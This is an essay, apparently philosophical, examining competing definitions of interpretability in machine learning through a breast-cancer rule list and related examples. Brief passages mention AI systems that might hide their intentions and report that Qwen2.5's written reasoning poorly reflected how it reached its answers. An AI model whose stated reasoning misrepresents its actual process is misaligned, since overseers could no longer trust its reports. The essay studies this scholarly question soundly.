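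A reader who can see the rules does not need to check agreement with the model case by case, because anyone who applies the same rules in the same order will agree with it on every input. Experiments would have to show whether people actually apply the rules in order. Adding an explanation to a black box makes checking harder, because if a simpler model stands in for the original, Barbiero and colleagues require both that the original agree with the simpler model and that the simpler model agree with the user.

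### Which reader, and for what purpose

If the doctor and the colleague can disagree about the same eight patients, interpretability must depend on the reader. Sokol and Flach, who prefer the word "explainability", put this into a formula:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The bar means "given". Transparency is what a person can see of the model, and the person understands the model by reasoning about what they see, using what they already know. Anyone can watch an object fall off a table, but how well they understand the fall depends on how much physics they know.

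Sokol and Flach require more than the ability to carry out a procedure. They compare a person who knows that flipping a switch turns on the light with one who knows about the circuit behind it. Only the second can apply the knowledge to other circuits. A clerk could likewise work through the breast-mass list without knowing what a mammogram is. Lay readers can also draw false conclusions from a model they can see in full. Sokol and Flach cite research by Bell and colleagues in which a drawing of a decision tree misled people without technical training into thinking that the input tested first was the most important. Readers of the breast-mass list could just as easily assume that shape and age matter most because they are in the first rule.

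How interpretable a model is also depends on the reader's purpose and time. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish understanding one decision from understanding a model's general pattern, and readers who have a minute from readers who have a day. A radiologist with a patient in the room needs one figure and the reason for it. A hospital ethicist looking for unfair treatment needs the whole list, has hours to study it, and will soon notice that four of its six antecedents mention age. The patient may need only one rule in everyday words. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest that specialists may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they already know, so the shortest model is not the best one for every expert.

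Doshi-Velez and Kim also explain why people need interpretability. Some problems are incomplete, meaning that nobody has written down everything that matters, and they distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty. Rule 3 of the breast-mass list rests on only 39 masses, so its 69.23% is uncertain, but a statistician can put a margin of error around it. The list also omits family history and the harm done by an unnecessary biopsy. A margin of error doesn't account for these omissions, but a doctor who can read the list can see what is missing and allow for it. When a problem is understood well enough, as they think aircraft collision avoidance is, people can trust a system without an explanation.

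### When the world or the reader changes

Delacroix (2022), in *Diachronic interpretability and machine learning systems*, asks why a system that is interpretable today might not be in five or ten years. Interpretability requires something people can interpret and people who can interpret it, and Delacroix argues that social change can damage both.

A pattern learned from one population may be useless for the next. The University of Birmingham's *Mind the gap* describes a related problem, concept drift, in which people use a system in a setting too different from the data behind it. The breast-mass list comes from masses found between 2003 and 2006. If hospitals began to screen much younger women, the list's percentages could be badly wrong for them, even though its wording would be just as clear. Delacroix warns that explanations can keep people from noticing this kind of mismatch.

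This looks more like a loss of accuracy than of interpretability. In Barbiero and colleagues' terms, the model, the doctor and the translation are all unchanged, and the equation never included the true diagnosis. Delacroix could reply that one reason people want an interpretable model is to judge whether it will work beyond its training data. A reader who can follow every rule but can no longer make that judgment has lost part of what interpretability was meant to provide.

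The argument about people relates more clearly to interpretability. Delacroix holds that ethical and legal practices depend on people continuing to argue about conflicting values, and that people can gradually lose the ability to do so. COHUBICOL's *Keep the change*, a response to a talk by Delacroix, compares this ability to a muscle that weakens when automated systems leave no room for hesitation and reflection.

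In *Habitual Ethics?*, Delacroix (2022) imagines twins, Aisha and Paul, whose remote-schooling program chooses their lessons. Aisha asks why her science lessons are easier than Paul's. In one version of the story, she gets a simplified approximation of the algorithm and doesn't know what to make of it. In another, the coordinator tells her that she would have been given harder lessons if her psychological test results had been different. She can understand this explanation, but it gives her no more say in her lessons and may become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

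Things go better when Aisha can compare several systems, including one that ignores the psychological tests. Their recommendations differ so much that she begins to doubt whether easy lessons are good for her. In Delacroix's preferred version, the school also regularly moves students between systems, asks them how it went, and invites parents and teachers to debate what the lessons are for. Delacroix calls this built-in chance to compare and object "ensemble contestability". It requires more than any of the three definitions, since Aisha could understand the cause of a decision and predict the next one but still have no grounds to challenge either. The story is a thought experiment, though, and Delacroix doesn't measure whether anyone's judgment gets weaker.

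Sometimes the model changes. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss cases in which a new version of a model gives a different output for the same input and expert users cannot say why. If a hospital relearned the breast-mass list from new data and the second rule disappeared, the 52-year-old would get her figure from a different rule. Both versions would be easy to read, but a doctor with last year's card would be following the wrong one. A doctor with both cards could see what had changed, but not why. The reason would be in the data, and Ferrario and Hatherley point out that such information may not exist in usable form, or may be too long or technical for a clinician during acute care. They propose thresholds so that users hear only about changes large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system, since announcing every update would swamp them.

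### Can a relative term still rank models?

Even if interpretability depends on the reader, the purpose and the year, one model can still be more interpretable than another for a given reader and task. It is a matter of fact which of two lists' outputs that reader predicts more accurately or faster. Similarly, how easy a book is to read depends on the reader, but teachers can still choose suitable books for nine-year-olds.

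To make such comparisons systematic, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a table with a row for each real task, a column for each method and, in each cell, a measure of how well people did that task with that method. One cell might record how much a tree fewer than four levels deep helped doctors to identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Two methods can be compared directly within a row. If one does better than the other in every row, it seems fair to call it more interpretable without qualification. This probably happens in some cases, since Sokol and Flach accept that certain models are too complex for anybody to understand. If the better method varies from row to row, there is no overall ranking, and researchers should specify the reader and the task.

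Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that filling in the table would be expensive, because every cell requires an experiment in a real application. They hope to run fewer experiments by finding the hidden factors that make tasks or methods alike, such as time pressure or the number of chunks. Researchers could then predict the untested cells, as recommendation systems predict a viewer's opinion of a film from other people's ratings.

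A deeper problem is that the cells record success at the task, which is not the same as understanding. A doctor who obeys a very accurate black box may make better decisions than one who thinks carefully about a slightly less accurate list, and the black box would then score higher in the table. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing tasks that require understanding, such as finding errors planted in the model, but the choice of task also affects the ranking. The short list about scores A and B would do very well if people had to predict its output, but probably badly if they had to find a planted error, because they cannot tell whether 7 is the wrong threshold for a score that nobody has explained.

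## Whether "interpretability" names one concept

People who disagree about whether a model is interpretable may be talking about different things. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) collects definitions from the machine-learning literature and identifies six papers that treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as the same and eight that distinguish them. The use of "transparent" also varies. In some papers it means that the model's parts make sense separately, and in others it is a synonym for "interpretable". Researchers may be confused about one concept, or they may be using one word for several.

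### From many motives to many concepts

Lipton thinks "interpretability" names several concepts, because people want it for different reasons and use different methods to get it. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, list the five aims Lipton mentions: trusting a model, finding causes, judging whether the model will work elsewhere, learning more about a decision, and making decisions fair. The methods range from keeping the model small to explaining it afterwards.

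These premises are too weak to support the conclusion. People want health for many reasons and pursue it through diet, drugs and surgery, but nobody infers that "health" stands for several concepts. Lipton adds that the motives sometimes conflict, which strengthens the argument a little. A hospital can reassure its patients with any plausible story about its model, but it needs a true account to find the model's errors.

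Lipton's different kinds of transparency are better evidence that "interpretability" names more than one concept, because a model can have one kind without another. The tiny neural network is simulatable but not decomposable, and the reverse is true of the linear model with 5,000 inputs. But separable things can belong to one concept, as eyesight and hearing are both part of health even though a person can have good eyesight and bad hearing. The hard cases show that interpretability has several parts, which may still have something in common. An obvious candidate is that in every case somebody understands something about a model, though who understands and what they understand vary.

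*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz 2024) offers a way to specify the "what" by dividing machine learning into five parts: the system in the world, the data, the function from inputs to outputs, the model that computes this function, and the procedure that trains the model. Each kind of interpretability is then defined by the part that someone wants explained and the parts that explain it. "Why is this patient's risk 78.13%?" is about an output, and the breast-mass list explains it. "Why does the list have a rule about spiculated margins?" is about the model, and the explanation is in the data and the random search. "Why are spiculated masses so often malignant?" is a question about the world, and the list can't answer it.

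Räz is a pluralist who accepts that there are many kinds of explanation in machine learning. This need not make "interpretability" meaningless. Räz hopes there is a limited set of reasonable questions, each with a limited set of acceptable answers, but admits that nobody has identified them yet.

### Krishnan's argument against interpretability

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that interpretability deserves so much attention in the first place. The argument runs roughly as follows:

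1. "Interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. Nobody can therefore judge whether a technical property captures what they mean.
2. In many cases, people who complain about black boxes want interpretability only as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or an end to discrimination.
3. They can pursue these ends in ways that involve nothing like an interpretation of the algorithm.
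4. A focus on interpretability therefore mistakes one possible solution for the problem and hides the others. Where possible, people should discuss the ends directly.

The case for the first premise rests partly on the claim that people confuse causes with justifications. In *Against Interpretability*, a summary of the paper, Pedeferri (2021) repeats Krishnan's comparison with a person who, when asked for the reasons behind an answer, describes which neurons fired. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) relies on a similar distinction between motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted, and normative reasons, which justify the act. The second rule of the breast-mass list explains why the patient's figure is 78.13%. Whether that figure justifies a biopsy depends on the harms of biopsies and missed cancers, which the list doesn't include.

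An example of the third premise comes from *EIS II*, a 2023 post by the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper. In 2015, Google's image software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers who try to fix this. Alice studies the network and identifies the neurons and weights that seem responsible, but when a colleague edits the model accordingly, it starts to label gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks. He notices that the training data contain very few Black people, adds more and retrains the model, which mostly solves the problem. Casper made up both outcomes, so the story illustrates the premise without supporting it. (A reader's comment below the post points out that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. That didn't require an understanding of the network either.)

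The premise even covers some of the usual arguments for readable models. A defendant who suspects a typing error in a COMPAS form doesn't need to know how the score works if a clerk can correct the form and recalculate the score.

It is harder to test for faults that nobody has thought of. A hospital can test a black box for bias against older patients because it already knows that such bias is possible, but few people would think to test whether an x-ray model relied on the word "portable". A person reading a rule list can notice a strange condition without looking for it.

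This fits one of the replies by Beisbart and Räz, who suggest that interpretability may be a useful all-purpose means, like money. People can describe everything they buy without mentioning money, but it still makes sense to have some. They also suggest that interpretability may be valuable in itself because understanding is a goal of science, but concede that this isn't enough, since scientists want to understand only what seems worth studying. The comparison with money is weak because the same money pays for everything, while the understanding a patient gets from a single rule may be no use to an auditor. If there are many kinds of interpretability, the reply works only for those that serve several ends. A short list seems to qualify, since the patient, the doctor and the auditor can all use it.

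Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, starts from the purposes that interpretability is meant to serve, as Krishnan recommends, and identifies two that opacity threatens in medicine: making sure that a model works for new patients, and helping doctors and machines to decide well together. Grote still favours interpretable models over explaining black boxes afterwards or relying on their track record. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, add that court precedents on medical negligence come under strain if a model's recommendation counts as much as a human instruction.

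Krishnan's conclusion is fairly modest. Pedeferri quotes Krishnan as denying that the paper makes a decisive case for abandoning the concepts. The second premise is only about "many" cases, so a stronger conclusion would be hard to draw from it.

### Explaining, understanding and interpreting

Krishnan's first premise is a challenge to find a clear meaning for "interpretability". Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) try to do so in *What is Interpretability?* and blame much of the confusion on writers who use "explain", "understand" and "interpret" interchangeably.

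Erasmus and colleagues use the example of an 18-layer neural network that grades the density of breast tissue on mammograms. It agreed with experts on 77% of the test images when there were four possible grades. According to a well-known philosophical account by Hempel and Oppenheim, one explains an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts. Anyone with access to the network can explain a grade this way, by deducing it from the numbers that encode the image, all the weights, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable grade. No human could follow the deduction, but Erasmus and colleagues point out that a deduction doesn't stop being valid when it gets longer. They argue that complexity doesn't prevent explanation on three other accounts either, which explain events by statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms. In this sense, neural networks are already explainable.

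Understanding requires an explanation, but it also depends on the person, such as on their ability to grasp the explanation. Complexity can therefore prevent understanding but not explanation. Erasmus and colleagues think that any trade-off is between accuracy and understanding, although researchers often say that accurate models are less explainable.

Interpretation, in their account, is something a person does to an explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. There are several ways to do it, and some of them work on the breast-mass list too:

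- **Keep what is being explained and change the explanation.** For example, someone could restate rule 4 with its full condition, so that a reader no longer needs the three rules above it.
- **Explain less.** A doctor can tell a patient about the one rule that decided her case. Erasmus and colleagues call this a local interpretation.
- **Approximate.** A small decision tree can stand in for a neural network if it usually gives the same answer. To agree more closely, the tree has to grow, and trees that match useful networks tend to be very large.
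- **Translate exactly.** An equivalent model in a more familiar form can help, just as a sentence can be clear in one language and incomprehensible in another.

A model is interpretable, then, if someone can provide such an interpretation. This definition has the odd result that an enormous network may qualify because researchers can approximate it, and the breast-mass list qualifies trivially because its explanation needs no improvement. Rudin would call only the list interpretable.

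Beisbart and Räz call the distinction between explainability and interpretability "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, so by "explainable" they can't mean something that every network already is. They also usually start with a model they want to understand, not an explanation they want someone to interpret. Räz objects that some poor explanations fit Hempel and Oppenheim's account, so fitting it proves little. Erasmus and colleagues themselves give the example of a deduction that salt will dissolve, which stays valid if one adds that somebody has put a hex on the salt. They accept it as a bad explanation.

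These objections weaken their definition more than their diagnosis. Whether there is a correct account of how a model reached its output is a separate question from whether anyone can understand that account, whatever the two questions are called.

David Broniatowski's *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2021 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the two words differently. Explaining an output means accurately describing the mechanism that produced it, often to improve the system. Interpreting it means relating it to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values. For the 52-year-old, the explanation is that her case stopped at the second rule, where 50 of 64 masses were malignant. The interpretation is that her risk is high enough for a biopsy. A doctor could interpret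 a black box's figure this way without knowing anything about its mechanism. According to Erasmus and colleagues, someone would have to explain the figure before there was anything to interpret.

| | "Interpretable" | "Explainable" |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | an observer can understand the cause of a decision | the same |
| Rudin | people can understand the model as it stands | a black box with explanations added |
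| Gambhir and colleagues | people can follow how the model works | a scientist can connect what it does with existing knowledge |
| Erasmus and colleagues | someone can make an explanation of it easier to understand | an explanation exists, however complicated |
| Broniatowski, for NIST | users can relate the output to their aims | someone can describe the mechanism accurately |

### Linear models and trees

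Even models that nearly everyone calls interpretable may not have much in common. In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) compares linear models with small decision trees. The comparison covers only how a person grasps the function from inputs to outputs, leaving aside whether the models are true to the world and how training produced them.

People understand a linear model through its formula. Each input contributes separately to the prediction, and the same change in an input always has the same effect. For example, ten extra years of age change every patient's prediction by the same amount.

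People understand a decision tree by how it divides cases into groups, and the figure for one group can't be inferred from the figure for another. A rule list also divides cases into groups. In the breast-mass list, aging from 50 to 61 raises the estimated risk of malignancy by almost 16 percentage points for a woman with a round, smooth-edged mass, by 7 points if the mass is irregular and spiculated, and not at all if it is round and spiculated.

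Räz looks for a mathematical property that makes both kinds of model interpretable and doesn't find one. Small trees are not generally linear, smooth, continuous or monotone (moving in only one direction as an input rises). The only functions in both families are constants, which are as easy to understand as a model can be but can't distinguish between patients because they give everyone the same prediction.

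Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) combines features of the two. It builds a function from straight pieces joined at chosen points, and it allows inputs to interact. It chooses the final model by balancing accuracy against a complexity penalty, which has one part for the number of variables and another for the number of splits. No theory determines how much each part should count, so users have to decide between two kinds of simplicity, having fewer variables and having fewer splits.

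Räz finds four things that make a model harder to grasp: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves, and more interaction between inputs. They don't combine into a single score. For example, interactions among many inputs usually make a function hard to picture, but a small tree can have them and still be easy to read because each interaction is a series of yes/no questions.

Räz calls this variety benign. Mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods and can still check whether a given proof works. Similarly, researchers can state clearly what makes a linear model or a tree interpretable, so Räz rejects Lipton's suggestion that the concept is ill-defined.

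The comparison with proofs arguably supports more unity than Räz claims, since "proof" is one concept although there are many ways to prove things. Räz also starts from the single idea that a model is interpretable to the degree that people grasp its function, and applies it to both linear models and trees. The comparison shows that no one formal property makes a model interpretable, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure interpretability with a formula. But "interpretable" could still mean the same thing for linear models and trees.

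### The insides of large neural networks

"Interpretability" is now also the name of a research field that studies what happens inside large neural networks, and this use is harder to fit with the others. Researchers in its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, try to work out the steps by which a trained network turns an input into an output.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin", they found internal features that represented Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Their method traces the steps in a simplified substitute for the model, and they report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

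Claude 3.5 Haiku is far too large for anyone to work through by hand, and its individual weights have no meaning that a person could state. By the standards that favour short rule lists, it is about as uninterpretable as a model can be. Yet it is a typical subject of interpretability research, where "interpretability" describes an activity or a finding about part of a model. The field also falls partly under each of Lipton's two questions. It aims to find out how the model works, which Lipton classes as transparency, but researchers use separate methods after training, as in post hoc explanation.

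Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, distinguishes two kinds of interpretability. Computer scientists typically ask how the network processes its inputs, which is mechanistic interpretability. A biologist or doctor is more likely to ask how the outputs relate to the world, which Oh calls phenomenological interpretability. Oh thinks approximate explanations can help with the second question if researchers state their limits and test them against evidence. In support, Oh argues that people trust human experts even though studies show that what experts attend to often differs from the reasoning they report. But people may trust experts only for their results, which would be a reason to rely on an accurate model, not on explanations added to it.

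In *EIS II*, Casper treats any technique that helps an engineer describe, evaluate or repair a model as interchangeable with interpretability tools. If it helps, "This model handles 85% of the data correctly" is as good an insight as the discovery of a circuit of neurons. Casper quotes Krishnan in support, but Krishnan would talk about the ends instead of interpretability, while Casper broadens the term to cover every means to those ends. The AUROC of 0.91 for the ovarian-tumor model ADNEX would then count as an interpretability result. People would have no word for the difference between a readable list and an accurate black box, which is the difference Rudin cares about. Casper considers the objection that mechanistic work deserves its own category because it could catch AI systems that hide their intentions, but replies that many harms involve no deception and that other methods can also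 help with those that do.

### Ambiguous or essentially contested?

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described some concepts, such as art and democracy, as "essentially contested". People give serious arguments for their own use of such a concept, but no argument, evidence or careful definition settles the dispute. Gallie set out seven conditions for a concept of this kind. Nobody in the debate about interpretability appears to have applied them to that concept, so the verdicts in this table are not based on published analysis.

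| Gallie's condition | Does interpretability meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word expresses approval. | Mostly. Researchers advertise their models as interpretable, though some definitions only describe. |
| What it approves of is complex. | Yes. Size, meaningful parts and ease of use all seem to matter. |
| People can weigh the parts differently. | Yes. Some would prefer the tiny neural network, others the large linear model. |
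| New circumstances can change the concept unpredictably. | Yes. The study of large networks has already done so. |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use. | Partly. Rudin and the defenders of post hoc explanation do, but many papers use the word without defining it. |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example. | Doubtful. |
| Continued competition plausibly helps to preserve or develop what was good in that example. | Unclear. |

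The last two conditions matter most here, because Gallie added them to separate contested concepts from confused ones. For democracy, the original example is a long tradition of demands for political equality. The nearest equivalent for interpretability would be linear models and small trees, which statisticians called interpretable well before the recent success of neural networks. But Lipton denies that these models are interpretable in themselves, and people who trace features inside a language model do not treat small trees as a standard to meet. So interpretability probably isn't essentially contested in Gallie's sense.

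"Interpretability" isn't simply ambiguous either, because people argue about which meaning has the better claim to the word, as nobody does with "bank". The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is only about words by banning the word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Most of Rudin's disagreement with Erasmus and colleagues would disappear, since both sides could accept that a network's weights can be written down and that nobody can follow them.

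A real disagreement would remain, however, because one can state it without the word "interpretable". *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a field split between researchers who think that people can explain only models designed for the purpose and researchers who think that they can explain black boxes as well. The two sides disagree mainly about how to ensure that an explanation is faithful, meaning true to the model's behaviour. Experiments could help to settle this disagreement, unlike disputes about democracy.

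### Choosing a definition for its job

If usage doesn't settle what "interpretability" means, people can decide what it should mean. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering. Biologists did something similar when they excluded whales from "fish", a word that had included them in everyday speech. The philosopher Sally Haslanger recommends starting with the purpose a concept should serve and choosing a definition that serves it. Beisbart and Räz see room for such work on interpretability. They suggest treating "interpretable" and "explainable" as the same and defining both in terms of understanding.

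Graziani and colleagues wanted to let engineers, lawyers and social scientists discuss AI and its regulation in the same terms. They drew on eight disciplines and invited 18 experts to an online meeting in April 2021. In their definition, to interpret a system is to translate and comment on how it produces its outputs, so that a person can understand the whole process. They also traced each term to its Latin or French roots, which seems less useful, since a word's history is a poor guide to what a regulation should require. The definition gives the professions a common starting point, but a regulator would still have to decide which people must understand the process, and how well.

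Erasmus and colleagues' definition also seems to work better as a practical proposal than as a description of how people use the word "interpretability". They want hospitals to keep complex, accurate models and still give each user an explanation that the user can understand. Their definition suits that purpose, but it also lets an approximation count as an interpretation. If a court needs to know why a particular defendant got a high score, an approximation that is wrong about that defendant would be worse than no explanation.

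Starting from the job again raises Krishnan's question of why anyone needs the word "interpretability" once the job is clear. A hospital that wants nurses to find the patients in most danger within a minute can test exactly that. The word is still useful if the same features of a model help with many jobs, because developers could then build those features in before they know who will use the model. These features may vary by field. The order of the rules matters a great deal to a nurse who has time to read only the top of a list, but perhaps very little to an auditor who will read all of it.

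## Defining interpretability by constraints, with monotonicity as the test

Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys a set of constraints that suit its domain and make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. They expect the features that make a model easy to use to vary by field. A hospital's risk score and an image classifier, for example, may need entirely different constraints, so the definition doesn't require all interpretable models to share one property. A falling rule list would qualify if the limits on its form, including the rule that risk never rises from top to bottom, help its readers.

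### Penalties and limits

The definition comes with a recipe for building such models:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f)

over all models f in the family F, subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

The training cases are z₁ to zₙ, and the loss measures how badly the model f does on one of them. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The penalty is larger for models that are harder to read, and C sets its weight. F is the family of models that the algorithm searches, such as all rule lists. Rudin and colleagues also regard the choice of family as an interpretability constraint.

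In *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, Ustun and Rudin (2014) used an earlier version of this formula and explained why it has both a penalty and a constraint. The penalty handles soft qualities, which the developer wants but will sacrifice for accuracy, and the constraint handles hard qualities, which the model must have regardless.

Sparsity, meaning how small a model is, can be either. Suppose an algorithm has to choose among three invented rule lists, and the penalty for each is its number of rules. The last three columns give the error rate plus C times the number of rules, with the lowest total in bold.

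| List | Error rate | C = 0.001 | C = 0.005 | C = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 rules | 14% | **0.152** | 0.200 | 0.380 |
| 7 rules | 15% | 0.157 | **0.185** | 0.290 |
| 3 rules | 19% | 0.193 | 0.205 | **0.250** |

Ustun and Rudin call C the price of interpretability because it is the most training accuracy the developer will give up for one unit of interpretability. At C = 0.005, the developer will give up at most half a percentage point for each rule removed. Cutting the list from twelve rules to seven lowers training accuracy by only a fifth of a point per rule, so the algorithm does it. Cutting it from seven to three lowers it by a full point per rule, so the algorithm stops at seven. A hard limit of five rules would allow only the three-rule list, even if the seven-rule list made no mistakes.

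Ustun and Rudin applied both kinds of control to linear models. Their examples include a hard limit of ten inputs and a rule that a model may use "male" or "female" but not both. With a soft penalty of 0.025 per input, their method produced a breast-cancer score that used only two cell measurements and misclassified 3.4% of the cases held back for testing. Researchers disagree about how much such restrictions usually reduce accuracy.

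Sparsity is the most familiar interpretability constraint, but Rudin and colleagues don't equate it with interpretability. They usually want sparse models for tables of meaningful inputs, such as age and number of past strokes, but not for photographs, because a model that recognised objects from a few pixels would be hard to understand. Their other examples of constraints include obedience to the laws of physics, a preference for certain inputs, and monotonicity, which restricts the direction in which an input can move the prediction.

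### Is obeying a constraint enough?

Every model satisfies some constraint. Requiring all the weights in a large neural network to be even numbers strictly limits its form but doesn't make it any easier to understand. The definition therefore depends on its requirement that the constraints make understanding easier. If it is enough that the developer meant them to help, a model could be interpretable even though nobody understands it. If they must actually help, somebody has to check with the model's readers, and the definition then relies on other definitions that mention what people understand or can do.

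The definition also looks circular. Under it, a model is interpretable if its constraints make it easier to understand, but "easy to understand" may just mean "interpretable". A separate test of understanding, such as whether doctors can predict the model's output, would avoid the circularity, but then the test would define interpretability, and the constraints would be a way to achieve it.

It is also unclear how much easier to read a model must become to count as interpretable, since a very long list can lose a rule and still be unreadable. Rudin and colleagues concede that a solution to their formula may not be interpretable enough to use, and add that a developer may prefer a slightly worse solution that is more useful. Their formula seems to be good guidance for engineers, but it works less well as a definition of interpretability.

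They leave it mostly to experts in the field to judge whether a constraint helps. They say the right definition may not be clear at the start of a project and may need several rounds of refinement with these experts.

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, object to this reliance on experts. A model has "ante-hoc" interpretability if it can be understood without an explanation added afterwards. They call the term overloaded because some researchers use it for models that obey domain constraints, others for transparent models, and others for any system that produces its explanation and prediction together. All these uses assume an observer who finds the model clear. Under the definition by constraints, this observer has technical training and knows the field. A medical model may therefore make sense to its engineers and the doctors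 who advised them, but not to a patient.

They also argue that transparency is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. A huge decision tree is fully transparent, yet a person needs further processing to get anything useful out of it. For example, an algorithm can take two neighbouring leaves and report which change in a patient's inputs would move her from one to the other. Such an explanation comes after training, like a post hoc one, but it is true to the model because it uses the model's own structure. The line between interpretable models and explained ones is thus less sharp than Rudin suggests.

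Sokol and Vogt align the definition by constraints with two of Lipton's kinds of transparency, decomposability and algorithmic transparency, and say that it gives up simulatability. This criticism seems mistaken, because a limit on the number of rules or inputs exists largely so that a person can work through the whole model. They think that fields such as healthcare need the highest level of intelligibility, and concede that the definition suits those fields best, as long as developers specify more than it now requires.

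Rudin and colleagues can reply that developers are free to choose constraints for patients, such as a ban on technical terms. They also compare interpretability with predictive performance, which researchers measure by accuracy, AUROC and many other scores. Researchers choose scores to suit the problem and don't demand a single best one. Rudin and colleagues doubt that interpretability has a single best definition either, and say that a measure is worth including if it helps with the problem at hand.

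The comparison fairly answers anyone who wants one definition for every field, but it is less help in deciding whether a particular measure is any good. A count of rules is only a proxy for understanding, unlike a count of missed cancers, which is correct or incorrect whoever reads it. Performance scores can mislead too. Rudin and colleagues mention a model for in vitro fertilisation whose reported AUROC was too high because the test included many obvious cases. Their comparison therefore suggests that a model can also do well on an interpretability measure without being much use to its readers.

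### Deriving constraints from premises

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, accept Rudin's idea of minimising error subject to interpretability constraints, but object that it includes no method for finding the constraints. Their method starts with premises about what a particular user needs. It turns each premise into a symmetry, a rule about how the model should behave when something changes, and then turns the symmetry into a constraint that a computer can check.

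They develop this definition for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to this user, so anything that makes a mass seem denser to a doctor must also raise the model's density score. The breast-mass list breaks this rule for a doctor who misreads its density codes, which give denser masses lower numbers.

The prediction must also depend only on concepts that the model and the user share. If the brightness of an image is not among them, changing it must not change the prediction. Finally, the model must combine the concepts in a way the user can follow. If the user can manage only straight-line relationships, each concept c must satisfy

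f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

for every step δ. The function f(c) = c passes this test, but f(c) = c² fails, because the right-hand side comes to c² + δ². For a user who thinks in categories, the prediction must stay the same within regions whose borders the user has fixed, such as an age band.

Barbiero and colleagues can measure how badly a model violates each constraint. They asked the language model Qwen2.5 for answers with written reasoning, and measured how much the answers depended on that reasoning. On a scale from 0 (the constraint holds) to 1 (the worst violation), the scores were consistently above 0.8, which suggests that the written reasoning was a poor guide to how the model reached its answers.

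Barbiero and colleagues argue that once the premises are set, whether a model is interpretable can be calculated without a user study. The choice of premises does depend on the user. They compare changing the premises with changing Euclid's postulates, which yields a different but equally consistent geometry. But physicists needed more than consistency to determine which geometry fits real space, and a hospital would likewise need more to determine which premises fit its radiologists. The method makes the assumptions explicit and the deductions checkable, but does little to settle who judges interpretability. Barbiero and colleagues also leave open whether their three premises are enough.

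In their comparison, linear models and decision trees fail all three symmetries because nothing in these models ensures that an input means what the user thinks it means. This complaint is reasonable when the inputs are pixels, but it seems harsh for a patient's age or for a spiculated margin that a radiologist has identified by eye.

Barbiero and colleagues also accuse Rudin and colleagues of making sparsity a central principle of interpretability, when it is useful only in some fields. But Rudin and colleagues agree that its value depends on the field, and Barbiero and colleagues quote Rudin saying so.

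### One input at a time

Monotonicity is a good test of the constraint approach because it has an exact definition and a plausible argument that it helps readers. A model is monotonically increasing in an input if raising that input, with all the others fixed, never lowers the prediction. In symbols, whenever a ≤ b,

f(x₁, …, a, …, xₙ) ≤ f(x₁, …, b, …, xₙ)

where a and b are two values of the same input, and the inequality holds for every combination of the other inputs. For a decreasing relationship, the second sign is reversed. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019), in *MonoNet*, call a function increasing only if this holds for every input. Developers can also choose a direction for some inputs and leave the rest free, as Ustun and Rudin do. In a linear model this is easy, since a weight that is zero or positive guarantees an increasing relationship.

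This invented model estimates the risk of malignancy from a patient's age and the number of suspicious signs on her mammogram:

| | No signs | One sign | Two signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 45 to 59 | 10% | 35% | 70% |
| 60 or over | 15% | 60% | 80% |

The risk never falls from left to right or from top to bottom, so the model is increasing in both inputs. If the 60% were 30%, the model would no longer be monotone, because a woman of 50 with one sign would have a higher risk (35%) than a woman of 65 with one sign.

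Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that monotonicity lets a reader reason about one input without knowing the others. They think people find linear models interpretable because it is obvious which way the output moves when an input changes. In other models, the direction may depend on the other inputs. A reader who knows that the model in the table is monotone can tell that a further suspicious sign will never lower a patient's risk, whatever her age. If a woman of 50 with one sign has a risk of 35%, the reader also knows that no older woman with at least one sign has a lower risk.

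Requiring a model to be increasing in every input rules out many models. With three yes/no inputs and a yes/no output, only 20 of the 256 possible models meet this requirement.

Monotonicity alone gives only the direction of an effect, while a linear model also gives its size. The inputs can still interact, as they do here, where a first suspicious sign adds 15 points for a woman under 45 and 45 points for a woman of 60 or over. Monotonicity also doesn't determine how two patients compare when one is older and the other has more signs.

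In the breast-mass list, predicted risk never falls as age rises, because every age condition sets a minimum and an older patient can only stop at the same rule or an earlier one. But a lobular mass can get a higher risk for being less dense, although radiologists generally find dense masses more suspicious. The list still satisfies the falling constraint, which concerns the order of the risks down the list, not how risk changes with any input.

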